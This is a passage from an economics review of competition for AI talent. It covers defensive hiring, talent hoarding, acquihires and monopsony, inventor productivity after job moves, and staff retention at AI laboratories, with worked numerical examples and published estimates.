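Gilbert lists the conditions under which a monopolist can keep its position by outbidding entrants. The firm that spends the most must be almost certain to win the patent, and the patent must keep out all competition except from the old technology. Entrants must have no other way into the market, and the monopolist must have no existing competitors. An entrant that wins the patent must also be unable to bargain with the monopolist over the new technology. Few of these conditions hold in AI.

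*Competition between AI foundation models* (Schrepel and Pentland, 2025) describes this competition as strong and dynamic. When there are several large developers, a firm that buys a startup to keep it out of the market pays the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit. This reasoning fits a 1985 result by John Vickers, which Gilbert cites. When several similar firms already compete and an invention would lower costs only slightly, a newcomer may value it more than any of them does.

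Competition between leaders also weakens the replacement effect. A leader that holds back a new product to protect its old one may lose the old product's profits to another large firm anyway. Shapiro argues that firms have more reason to innovate when customers will move to whoever offers the better product. AI leaders should therefore do more of their own research than Arrow's monopolist would, although the pressure varies by firm. Google has had a large search business to protect, whereas OpenAI had no comparable older product.

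The price of startups rises too. If a second large firm would pay 70 for the startup in the example, the leader has to pay at least that much and gains no more than 5 from the purchase. OpenAI and Google competed in this way over Windsurf. Some of this competition may be defensive, with firms hiring researchers partly to make them scarcer for others. Higher prices hurt buyers but help fund the next round of startups.

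Ideas also spread quickly in AI. Many recent deals include only non-exclusive licences, staff can leave, and other laboratories can often reproduce a method once they know it works. If a second startup released an equivalent product, the leader in the example would have to pay at least another 50 to keep that product off the market. It would then have spent at least 100 on protection that was worth 75 when it bought the first startup.

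Economists disagree about whether fast copying discourages invention. Shapiro argues that it does, because an inventor whose competitors quickly catch up earns little. Bessen and Maskin (1999) note that software, semiconductors and computers were very innovative despite weak patents. They argue that in industries where each invention builds on earlier ones, a firm can later profit from its competitors' improvements. When the United States extended patent protection to software in the 1980s, the firms that took out patents did not become more productive or do more research relative to their size.

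In an industry like that, a leader that buys a startup gets a head start of uncertain length. It may gain more from what the team invents next, if its members stay and remain productive.

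## Can a leader protect its position by hiring people its rivals need?

A market leader can slow an entrant down without buying it, by hiring the researchers the entrant would need. Economists call this defensive hiring. The motive is the same as in Gilbert and Newbery's model, where a monopolist patents new technology before an entrant can. Even if the leader's new researchers invent nothing, hiring them leaves fewer for entrants and drives up wages, so some entrants can no longer afford the researchers they need.

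### How a higher wage keeps entrants out

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, model an industry with one incumbent and many potential entrants, which all recruit from the same pool of researchers. If the incumbent innovates, it earns more. If an entrant innovates, it takes over the whole market and the incumbent earns nothing. The model has these quantities:

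- w is a researcher's wage, which is the same at every firm.
- π is the incumbent's profit from its current product, before research costs.
- γ is the size of an innovation, a number above 1. A firm that innovates earns γπ instead of π.
- ι is the fixed cost of entering the market, which an entrant pays if it succeeds.
- k is an entrant's efficiency, meaning its chance of innovating with the one researcher it employs. Some entrants have a higher k than others.
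- φ is the incumbent's efficiency, meaning the chance of an innovation that it gets from each unit of researchers.
- n is the number of researchers the incumbent employs.
- f is the chance that an entrant innovates and displaces the incumbent.

The incumbent first sets the wage, w. Each entrant then decides whether to hire a researcher at that wage. Its expected profit is k(γπ − ι) − w, so it enters only if k exceeds w/(γπ − ι). A higher wage raises this threshold, so the entrants with the lowest k drop out, the incumbent hires the researchers they would have employed, and f falls.

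The incumbent chooses the wage that maximises (γ − 1)φπn + (1 − f)π − wn, which is the value of its own innovations, plus the profit it expects to keep from its current product, minus its payroll.

The incumbent has monopsony power, which is an employer's power over wages when workers have few other places to go. It would like to use that power to pay researchers less than they are worth to it, because each extra hire raises the pay of everyone it already employs. But it also has a reason to pay more, because a higher wage protects its current profit.

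To see which motive is stronger, suppose the incumbent starts by paying (γ − 1)φπ, the value of the innovations it expects from a unit of researchers. At that wage, any extra researchers are worth exactly what they cost. If the incumbent raises the wage slightly, it must pay the increase to all n of its researchers, but the raise also lowers f and saves some of π. If that saving exceeds the added wages, the defensive motive dominates and the incumbent pays researchers more than their inventions are worth to it.

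### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional. The supply of researchers is fixed at one unit, whatever the wage. The incumbent earns 100 from its current product, and an innovation would raise that to 120 (π = 100, γ = 1.2). Entry costs 65, so a successful entrant keeps 55. A full unit of researchers gives the incumbent a 10% chance of innovating (φ = 0.1), so the unit is worth 2 to it. There is also one unit of potential entrants, whose efficiencies are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4.

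At a wage of w, potential entrants with an efficiency below w/55 stay out. They make up a share w/22 of all potential entrants, and the incumbent hires the same share of the researchers. The chance that the incumbent is displaced is 0.2 − w²/2420. The table compares an incumbent that ignores how its wage affects this chance with one that takes this into account.

| | Ignoring displacement | Counting displacement |
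|---|---|---|
| Wage for a unit of researchers | 1 | 11 |
| Share of researchers the incumbent hires | 4.5% | 50% |
| Chance that an entrant displaces the incumbent | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Chance that the incumbent innovates | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Total chance of an innovation | 20.4% | 20.0% |

The defensive incumbent pays 11 for researchers whose inventions are worth only 2 to it. It spends 5.5 on payroll and gets innovations worth 1 and protection worth about 5. Its expected profit rises only from 80.1 to 80.5 because wages use up most of the benefit.

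Total innovation falls only slightly, because the least efficient entrants leave first. Those with a k below 0.1 would have used a researcher less efficiently than the incumbent does. If the incumbent paid a wage of 5.5, the total chance of an innovation would rise to about 21.3%. At higher wages, it drives out entrants that are more efficient than itself, and innovation falls. Defensive hiring therefore harms innovation only when the incumbent is less efficient than the entrants it keeps out.

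### When the defensive motive dominates

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues find that the defensive motive is more likely to dominate when innovations are small, entry is expensive, and many potential entrants are close to the threshold. In each case, a modest rise in researchers' wages deters many entrants. The result is also stronger when higher pay draws few new researchers into the field, because otherwise the incumbent has to hire the newcomers too or leave them available to entrants.

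The results in this example depend heavily on the cost of entry. If entry cost 45 instead of 65, the incumbent would pay 3 and hire only 10% of researchers, and the chance of displacement would be 19.8%. If entry cost 70, the incumbent would pay 20 and hire every researcher. No entrant could then innovate, and the total chance of an innovation would be only 10%. Defensive hiring can make sense in this model, but the strength of the incentive depends on numbers that are hard to measure.

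A firm with few researchers has more reason to hire defensively than a firm with many researchers and the same profit to protect, because it must pay the higher wage to fewer people. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think the leading American technology firms are in this position, since they have very high market values but employ a fairly small share of all relevant researchers.

The AI industry differs from the model in other ways. Several large firms compete for the same people, so defensive hiring, like a defensive purchase, also benefits the leader's large rivals. The innovations that worry AI leaders may be large, which would make them harder to deter. But an AI firm can offer one researcher an exceptional salary without immediately matching it for everyone else. The incumbent in the model cannot, so real defensive hiring may be cheaper than the model suggests.

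### How quickly researchers change fields

A leader can make researchers scarce only if higher pay doesn't soon attract more of them. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured this with American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, which covered more than seven million inventors. They used the stock market's reaction to new patents to estimate what inventors could expect to earn in each of 132 fields. When the value of patents in a field rose by 10%, the amount of inventors' work in that field rose by only about 1.4%. This ratio, called the elasticity of supply, is 0.14.

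The elasticity fell from 0.17 in 1970–1995 to 0.07 in 1996–2019. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect it fell because research has become more specialised, which makes it harder to change fields. For comparison, they cite a survey in which a 1% rise in expected earnings made students 0.74% more likely to choose an occupation.

These estimates depend on the assumption that inventors' rewards follow the market value of their patents. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also used actual wages to estimate the elasticities. They got about 20 for other occupations and 2.57 for research occupations, though the research estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both methods suggest that researchers respond less to pay than other workers do, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

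Researchers respond more over longer periods, with a ten-year elasticity of about 0.12 to 0.3, depending on the decade. A biologist can't become a computer scientist within a year, but a biology student can switch fields at graduate school. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to document a major shift of AI talent towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. This shift could reflect defensive hiring, but it could equally reflect better pay, data and computing power at those firms.

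### What happens when incumbents spend more on research

If defensive hiring is common, fewer new firms should appear when incumbents spend more on research. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found that when listed companies in an American industry spent more than usual on research, fewer new firms appeared over the next five years and fewer young companies went public. Productivity also grew more slowly, both across the industry and at other listed companies. The links with entry and productivity were stronger where the supply of researchers was less elastic, as the model predicts.

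Companies that spent 10% more on research also lasted about 0.07 years longer on the stock market, which is less than a month. This link, too, appeared stronger where supply was less elastic, but the evidence is weak. The estimated difference was −0.24 with a standard error of 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance, although the paper marks it as statistically significant.

The lifespan results are also weak evidence about today's technology leaders. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues counted only companies that joined the stock market after 1970 and left it before 2019, which excludes Microsoft, Apple and Amazon because they are still listed. The sample also leaves out companies with foreign operations. And leaving the stock market is not always a sign of failure, since a company can leave because another firm bought it at a good price.

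All these results are correlations, because companies choose their own research budgets. As an industry matures, its established firms may spend more on research while fewer newcomers see an opening, even if nobody hires defensively. Strong companies may both spend more and survive longer. Research spending can also deter entrants simply by producing better products. The link between research spending and productivity is negative within an industry over time, but industries that spend more on research tend to have faster productivity growth.

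The differences between industries are better evidence for defensive hiring, because there is no obvious reason why a maturing industry or a better product would matter more where researchers are slow to move. But these differences appear only with the short-run elasticities, which measure how many researchers move within a year. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that incumbents respond mainly to short-run scarcity. They explain that high pay today attracts more researchers to the field later, and the incumbent then has to employ these people too, often for more than they are worth to it. This makes defensive hiring less attractive when many researchers can enter the field later.

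Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call their ten-year results statistically insignificant, but their tables show significant differences in both entry and lifespan, in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The association between more research by incumbents and less entry was stronger where the long-run supply of researchers was more elastic. The short-run and long-run measures of elasticity are almost unrelated across industries, so the result depends heavily on which measure a study uses.

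Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also simulated the American economy to see how much defensive hiring might matter. Incumbents initially employed 48% of researchers, a figure from Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag's study of inventors. When the elasticity of supply fell from 0.17 to 0.07, that share rose to 54.8%, and researchers' pay advantage over other workers rose from 12% to 18.4%. The yearly chance of displacement fell from 13% to 12.6%, and technological growth fell from 1.30% to 1.27%. After thirty years, technology would be about 1% less advanced than it would otherwise have been.

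Even this small loss depends on how well incumbents use researchers. In the simulation, incumbents are only as efficient as the least efficient potential entrant, in line with earlier studies. That assumption may be wrong for AI, where a researcher at a large firm may have far more computing power than one at a startup.

### Hiring a team before a rival can

A firm may also want to keep a team from a particular rival. Benkert and colleagues call it talent hoarding when a firm employs people who would be more productive elsewhere. In their model, two firms compete in one market and a startup operates in another. The startup threatens neither firm, but its staff would make either of them more efficient. The size of the gain depends on whether the startup and the buyer are a good match, and each firm knows only whether it would be a good match itself.

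Suppose two rival firms each earn 100 and a startup earns 10. If the startup is a good match for the firm that buys it, the buyer's profit would rise to 125 and its rival's would fall to 80. If it is a poor match, the buyer's profit would rise only to 105 and its rival's would fall to 95. One firm discovers the startup first and can make an offer. If it doesn't buy, the other firm can make one.

The startup will accept 10, which is what it earns on its own. A poor-match buyer would then be left with 95, less than the 100 it earns now. But if it declines and the other firm is a good match, the other firm will buy the startup and leave it with 80. If the chance that the other firm is a good match is λ, declining leaves the poor-match firm with 100 − 20λ on average, so buying is better when λ is above one quarter. The staff would have been more productive at their own startup, since the startup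 and the buyer together earned 110 before the purchase and would earn 105 after it.

The buyer can't license the team to its rival, as it could license a patent. But if the startup also has useful technology, the buyer can sell that to the rival and keep the people, which makes hoarding them cheaper. If technology accounted for half the startup's value, the threshold in the example would fall from 25% to about 23.5%.

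The result weakens if both firms know about the startup from the beginning. A good-match firm would pay up to 30 for it, the difference between earning 125 and 95. A poor-match firm would pay up to 25, the difference between 105 and 80. The good-match firm therefore outbids the other, and the people go where they are most productive. This makes hoarding more plausible for an obscure team than for AI researchers whom every large firm already knows.

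Hoarding is also harder when founders have more bargaining power. If they could get half of the extra value a deal creates, they would want compensation for giving up the chance of a better deal with the second firm, and the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%. Hoarding disappears when a market has very many firms, because each has little to lose from one stronger rival. But it may be more common with three firms than with two, since a third firm makes it more likely that someone is a good match.

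A dominant firm may hoard talent more readily because it has more profit at stake. Suppose a firm earning 200 would gain 7 from hiring someone who is a poor match, but would lose 35 if that person joined a challenger and was a good match there. It would pay 10 for the hire, 3 more than its direct gain, once the chance of that loss exceeded about 9%. The leader has less reason to act against a competitor that has not yet entered the market, because it may never enter.

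Hoarding doesn't always hurt customers. The buyer becomes somewhat more efficient and may pass part of the gain on to its customers, but the startup's customers lose its product. Banning acquihires would also stop good matches, and a regulator usually can't tell them from hoarding. Benkert and colleagues therefore don't recommend a ban.

In their model, a firm that hired people only to keep them from a rival has no reason to go on paying them once the rival no longer wants them. A downturn that hits both firms can therefore lead to more layoffs. Benkert and colleagues suggest that this may have added to the technology layoffs of 2022, although the end of the pandemic boom and higher interest rates also played a part. They have not tested the model on data, and doing so would be difficult because outsiders can't observe how well a team would suit each possible employer.

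### Buying a startup to hold down pay

Defensive hiring raises researchers' wages, but a firm may also buy a startup to lower them. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2023) offers this as a reason why buyers pay a startup's shareholders when they want only its staff. The startup is often the buyer's main competitor for those employees, and it stops bidding for them after the purchase.

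For example, an employee might produce 60 a year at a startup and 100 at a large firm. She enjoys working at the startup and values that at 20. The lowest wage anyone can pay her is 10. If the large firm tries to poach her, the startup will offer up to 60 to keep her. The large firm must match that and add 20 for the enjoyment she would give up, so it pays her 80.

If the large firm buys the startup instead, the shareholders will want 50, because if nobody else were bidding for her, they could earn 60 from her work and pay her 10. The large firm then also pays her 10.

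| | Poaching | Acquihire |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's wage | 80 | 10 |
| Payment to shareholders | 0 | 50 |
| Buyer's total cost | 80 | 60 |
| Buyer's gain | 20 | 40 |

The buyer saves 20, the amount the employee loses by giving up a workplace she liked, and the shareholders gain 50. Both gains come at her expense, because she earns 70 less than if the buyer had poached her.

The purchase can also move people to a firm where they are worth less. Suppose she would produce only 70 at the large firm but is worth 80 at the startup, counting her enjoyment. Poaching her would fail, but the large firm can still buy the startup and hire her for a total of 60, and gain 10.

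Bar-Isaac and colleagues show that a large firm can profit from buying a startup to get an employee who is more productive at the startup, even if she doesn't care where she works. Suppose she produces 60 at the startup and 50 at the large firm. The large firm threatens to poach her if the startup refuses to sell. The startup would have to pay her 50 to keep her, leaving 10 for its shareholders, so they would sell for as little as 10. The large firm would then earn 30 after paying her the minimum wage. A startup can't use the same tactic because it can't afford to buy the large firm.

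Buying is less attractive when the large firm needs only some of the staff, since it has to pay for the whole startup. In the first example, with several equally productive employees, the firm would do better to poach if it could use fewer than about 71% of them. Google paid Character.AI's investors although it hired only a minority of the staff. It may have done so because the people it hired were worth far more than the others, or to avoid legal trouble. In the model, the firm always prefers to buy if staff are productive only as a complete team.

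PYMNTS's *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025) extends the argument to license-and-hire deals, in which paying off the investors can also eliminate the workers' main alternative employer. Inflection fits this part of the argument because the remaining company could hardly have bid against Microsoft for its former staff.

### Do these strategies raise or lower researchers' pay?

The two predictions about pay differ because they rest on different assumptions about competition. In the defensive-hiring model, many entrants remain in the market and the incumbent has to outbid them. Bar-Isaac and colleagues consider one startup and one large firm, so buying the startup leaves only one bidder. A buyer gains less by removing the startup when more firms would compete for the same people.

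Outside offers matter a great deal in AI. In a presentation at a CMA workshop, Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) cite the OpenAI employees who threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and whose threat got the decision reversed. The presentation also mentions emails about recruitment between Eric Schmidt of Google and Steve Jobs of Apple, and a case that cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Large technology firms evidently care about competition for their staff.

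Leading AI researchers are paid very highly, which fits defensive hiring better than wage suppression. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* reports a panellist's comment that the theory of employer power is hard to reconcile with complaints about AI salaries. But high pay alone doesn't rule out wage suppression, because a researcher who receives $5 million might have received $8 million if her startup had still been able to bid. It doesn't prove defensive hiring either, because firms would also bid heavily for people who could greatly improve their products.

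Both effects can occur in the same deal. The founders of an AI startup usually have several possible employers and can negotiate large packages, while less well-known engineers may have only the startup and the buyer. A leader could therefore drive up the pay of famous researchers, as in the defensive-hiring model, and still save money on the rest of the team. The people it underpays would have more reason to leave later and start a new company, which would pose the same threat to the leader.

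## Do hired and acquired people stay, and do they keep inventing?

Defensive hiring can benefit a dominant firm even if the new researchers invent nothing. But if the firm wants to keep innovating by acquiring talent, those people need to stay and keep inventing. To find out whether they do, economists have tracked inventors and acquired employees across jobs.

### What happens to inventors who join incumbents

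In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) linked 3.6 million American patents to government records of jobs and earnings in 45 states to follow about 760,000 inventors between 2000 and 2016. They define an incumbent as any firm at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees, whether or not it leads its market, and a young firm as one less than six years old. The share of inventors working for incumbents rose from 48.9% in 2000 to 57.3% in 2016, while the share at young firms fell from about 14% to 7.5%.

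Akcigit and Goldschlag then looked at inventors who changed jobs. They paired each inventor who joined a young firm with one who joined an incumbent in the same sector during the same quarter. The paired inventors were close in age and had similar patent records in each of the four years before the move. To compare earnings, they paired inventors with similar past pay instead of similar patent records. The table shows how the incumbents' recruits differed from the young firms' recruits after the move.

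| Measure | Incumbents' recruits compared with young firms' recruits |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications (later granted) | 6% lower |
| Citations received | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Share of citations that go to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

The annual gap in patents widened from 0.023 in the year of the move to 0.052 four years later, which is about 8% of what these inventors had produced before. Goldschlag's later summary, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (2026), gives a smaller average gap of about 4%. Akcigit and Goldschlag picked the pairs to be alike, so the two groups' nearly identical records before the move are only weak evidence that the comparison is fair.

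Patenting fell in both groups. The inventors had averaged about 0.6 patents a year before they moved. Afterwards, the young firms' recruits produced about 0.13 fewer a year and the incumbents' recruits about 0.16 fewer. Part of this decline is probably due to the sample, which leaves out inventors with no patents in the four years before the move. It therefore contains many people who had just had a productive spell and would have slowed down anyway. The 6% is the difference between the two declines, and doesn't show what the inventors would have done if they had stayed. Akcigit and Goldschlag also didn't compare the recruits with the incumbents' long-standing staff, which would be the most useful comparison for a firm choosing between hiring and internal research.

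### Do incumbents shelve their recruits' ideas?

Akcigit and Goldschlag explain the results with a model in which incumbents hire inventors and then shelve their ideas. Suppose an incumbent earns 100, and an inventor's idea would raise this to 120 but cost 40 to put into practice. An entrant with the idea would earn 80 and drive the incumbent out of business. The incumbent would not use the idea itself, because it would spend 40 to gain 20, but it can protect its 100 by hiring the inventor. If the two have equal bargaining power, the incumbent pays the inventor 90, more than the entrant could pay. It then shelves the idea, so the inventor earns more but produces less.

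The results fit this model, but Akcigit and Goldschlag say their estimates are not causal. They also can't observe which ideas a firm shelved. If incumbents shelved most of their recruits' ideas, patenting would fall by far more than 6%, so the practice is probably uncommon. The increase in self-citation suggests that recruits instead spend more of their time improving the firm's existing technology. Large firms have more patents of their own to cite, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the increase when Akcigit and Goldschlag simulated random citations.

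Selection could also produce the gap. An inventor who is running out of ideas may prefer a secure salary at a large firm, and patent records would not show this in advance. But selection can work the other way. Wu (2024) found that computer scientists whose new paper had a matching patent application were 35% more likely to move to a top technology firm. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, identifies the quality of an inventor's work as one reason some moved and others did not. If incumbents attract people who are more promising than their records show, the true effect of joining one is worse than the estimate.

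Incumbents might instead keep more inventions secret, but this explains Akcigit and Goldschlag's results poorly. A firm that patented selectively would probably patent its best inventions, which would raise its citations per patent, yet citations per patent fell by 11%. Among all inventors, those at incumbents also filed about 5% more applications than those at young firms, so incumbents don't seem reluctant to patent. Secrecy matters more in AI, where it affects papers as well as patents. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo in 2025 on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. A researcher who joined DeepMind that year could therefore have published less without doing less research.

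Some recruits may do useful work that nobody patents, such as making a product cheaper to run. Inventors at incumbents are less likely to be managers than those at young firms (23% against 31%), so management, the most obvious example of such work, doesn't seem to explain the gap in patenting. Young firms may also patent more eagerly because patents can help them attract investors, which would explain some of the gap.

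An employer's size may affect an inventor's output in two opposite ways. Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) used changes in the supply of university graduates to estimate how colleagues affect each other. When a firm had 10% more inventors, each inventor's output, weighted by citations, rose by 2.2%. But inventors at firms with more non-inventors tended to produce less. A big technology company usually has both a large laboratory and a large workforce outside it, so a recruit could become more or less productive after joining.

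### What recruits bring to their new employer

An inventor who files fewer patents after a move may still be valuable if colleagues learn from her. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for firms in other countries. They found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge under three conditions:

- The new employer was less dependent on its own past technology.
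- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
- The engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies.

These conditions favour a newcomer, or an established firm entering a new field. A firm that hires more people in a field it already leads meets none of them, although it might still benefit from their skills.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured how much more a firm used an inventor's old ideas after hiring her. They took nearly 4,000 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms, and paired each with a patent from the same year and technology whose inventor had not moved. They then compared how often the hiring firm cited each patent in the pair.

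| Citations per patent per year by the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Comparison patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

The firms already cited their future recruits' patents more often before hiring them, presumably because firms look for people whose work is relevant to them. Comparing the two groups only after the move would have suggested that hiring increased citations by at least 484%. Allowing for the earlier difference, Singh and Agrawal put the increase at about 202%, and the published version of *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) reports 219%. The increase is small in absolute terms, at about one extra citation per patent every forty years.

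Almost half of the increase came from the recruits themselves, who kept building on their own earlier work. Only about a third came from inventors who had never collaborated with them, and the rest came from their collaborators. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruits' share to shrink as colleagues absorbed what they knew, but it stayed high for years. They conclude that firms often hire people to exploit their ideas, and that colleagues learn much less from recruits than earlier studies had assumed.

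This affects how much a firm gains from a recruit. If colleagues learn her methods, the firm keeps those methods when she leaves. If she remains their main user, she can demand much of their value in pay, because she could take them to a competitor. The results come from patents with a single inventor, so they may understate how quickly knowledge spreads in AI laboratories, where researchers usually work in teams and share code.

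### Why a star's performance may not travel

People who did outstanding work for one employer don't always repeat it for the next. In a 2008 article, Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied top-ranked stock analysts at American investment banks. Those who changed employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. But analysts who moved with colleagues, or to a bank with better resources, showed no significant decline. This suggests that some of what looked like individual talent had come from their colleagues and their employer's resources.

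Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell found something similar among inventors. They studied teams in which an inventor died young, because a death breaks up a team for reasons unrelated to its work. Eight years later, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less and had about 15% fewer citation-weighted patents than similar inventors. The effect was strongest in close-knit teams. Kim (2020) cites this study in *Organizational Mismatch* as a reason to buy a startup instead of hiring its best people one by one. Buying the whole company also means the buyer doesn't have to work out who contributed what.

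Inventors' location seems to matter less than their colleagues. Sharoni (2023) cites evidence that inventors patent more after they move to a cluster of innovative firms. But Jin and colleagues find that the advantage of cities with such clusters largely disappears once they account for which firms are there and how many inventors each employs.

The evidence on analysts is fairly encouraging for a leading AI firm. A researcher who leaves a startup for a firm with far more computing power is moving to an employer with better resources. If the firm hires several members of the team, it may preserve much of what made them productive, provided they stay and the firm lets them keep working together.

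### How long acquired staff stay

Kim used American census data to compare people who joined a firm through an acquisition with people the same firm hired normally in the same year. The data cover 3,700 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires. Kim matched the two groups on earnings, age and gender, and excluded the startups' founders and earliest employees because they might have influenced the sale.

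Kim found that 34% of acquired workers left in the first year after the acquisition, versus 12% of comparable regular hires. An earlier draft, described in Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives 33%. The real loss was larger, because Kim counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters, and about a tenth of the startups' employees did not. So of every 100 startup employees, not counting founders and early employees, roughly 59 would still have been with the buyer a year later.

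The gap narrowed over the next two years, and by the third year acquired workers were only about 15% more likely to have left. Many of those who left did so quickly, and the others settled in.

Kim's explanation is that regular hires choose their employer and acquired workers don't. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each firm was by how many of its former employees had gone on to join other startups. When the startup scored higher than its buyer, acquired workers were much more likely to leave. The same mismatch between old and new employer made almost no difference to whether regular hires left.

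Acquired workers in the top quarter of the firm's pay range were more likely to leave than other acquired workers, though only from the second year, while regular hires in the top quarter were less likely to leave than other regular hires. Kim suggests that the best-paid acquired workers were waiting for their shares to vest (become theirs to keep), which often begins after a year. A buyer that wants a startup mainly for its best engineers may therefore lose them soon after their first shares vest.

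The census data don't distinguish people who resigned from people the buyer dismissed. Kim argues that dismissals are not the main explanation, because acquired workers who left were not much more likely to become unemployed than regular hires who left. Buyers also lost similar shares of acquired staff whether or not the startup owned patents. Buyers that wanted only the technology would probably have dismissed more people at startups with patents. This evidence is indirect, since a dismissed engineer could easily have found another job in those years.

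Experienced buyers were no better at avoiding mismatched startups, but they became better at keeping the staff. Each earlier startup purchase reduced the extra departures from a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), adds that the gap was smaller when the founders stayed, when employees had worked at the startup for a long time, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. *Acqui-hires*, a study of how buyers integrate such teams, also links early departures by founders to a poor fit between what the team knew and how the buyer organised it. Buyers were more likely to keep a team together when its know-how was disruptive.

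Keeping an acquired team separate gives the buyer's other employees fewer chances to learn from it. Singh and Agrawal found that some of the increased use of a recruit's ideas came from her collaborators. A buyer may therefore have to choose between retaining people and learning from them.

Acquired employees who leave may also become competitors. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020), Kim found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which a startup's employees founded companies. He suggests that employees may leave to pursue ideas that the new owner gives low priority. Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024) gives the example of Hybritech, a biotechnology startup that the drug company Lilly bought in 1986. Most of its senior managers soon left, and former employees started several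 companies that competed with Lilly.

License-and-hire deals may lead to fewer early departures than Kim found among acquired workers, because each person can refuse the buyer's offer and the founders usually move too. But people hired this way also have excellent job options elsewhere, which made acquired workers more likely to leave in Kim's data.

### How long researchers stay at AI laboratories

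AI laboratories don't publish comparable figures on departures, so outsiders estimate them from public profiles. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used LinkedIn to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% |

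The people in this sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figures predate the bidding of summer 2025. The figures cover all kinds of employees, including sales and office staff. Meta's figure is weak evidence of whether its AI researchers stay, because SignalFire could not separate them from the rest of the company.

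If people kept leaving at the same rate, about a third of Anthropic's recruits and one in seven of OpenAI's would remain after ten years. The real shares would probably be higher, since people who have settled in are less likely to leave. Even so, a laboratory that relied on a single round of hiring would lose many of the people it hired within a decade.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. These ratios depend partly on size, because a larger laboratory has more people who could leave.

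Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent figures that exclude managers and executives. In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan reports that DeepMind was hiring about two such people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the spring of 2023. In 2025 Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

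These ratios depend on growth as well as retention, so a fast-growing laboratory will have a higher ratio than a slower-growing one even if people leave both at the same rate. Zeki estimates that technical staff has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Suppose each had 100 people and lost 10 in a year. To grow that fast, DeepMind would have to hire 37 people and Anthropic 162, so their ratios would be 3.7 to 1 and 16 to 1. Much of the difference between the two could come from growth alone. The fall in DeepMind's ratio is more informative, but it could reflect slower hiring, more departures or both.

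Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems at DeepMind, because 19.2% of the people who left in the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left. The number of specialists would then have grown, though those who left may have been more experienced.

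Laboratories also lose researchers they developed themselves. Thirteen of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left DeepMind. The company had also moved most of the 29 to other projects in the year before July 2026, so the team had largely broken up even among those who stayed. Current and former staff told Nolan that people left because of cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Some had joined to do open-ended research and disliked the shift towards products.

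Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that top researchers care about computing power and influence over what gets built. High pay and senior positions don't guarantee that they stay. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, and Thinking Machines, a well-funded startup, lost four of its co-founders within a year. Axios points out that such departures interrupt projects and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same small group of people.

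Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought Noam Shazeer back to the company in August 2024. He became a co-leader of its Gemini models, but left for OpenAI in June 2026. Google keeps the models he helped build and whatever his colleagues learned from him, but his next ideas will belong to OpenAI.

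## What happens to innovation and to new startups after a large firm buys into a field?

A firm that buys a startup keeps the startup's patents and software even if the staff soon leave. But someone still has to develop them, and other people have to keep founding startups if the firm wants to buy more later. Economists have studied both problems, mostly with patent and venture capital data, and their results conflict.

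### Patenting in the fields where large firms buy

In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) studied 1,190 purchases of small, young companies by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. They matched the companies to American patents and, where they could, to public résumés, mostly from LinkedIn.

Only about a third of the startups held patents, ranging from 17% of Facebook's purchases to 70% of Qualcomm's. The median price was $259 million for startups with patents and $100 million for the rest. The patent results therefore cover a minority of the deals, and probably few of those that firms made mainly to hire people.

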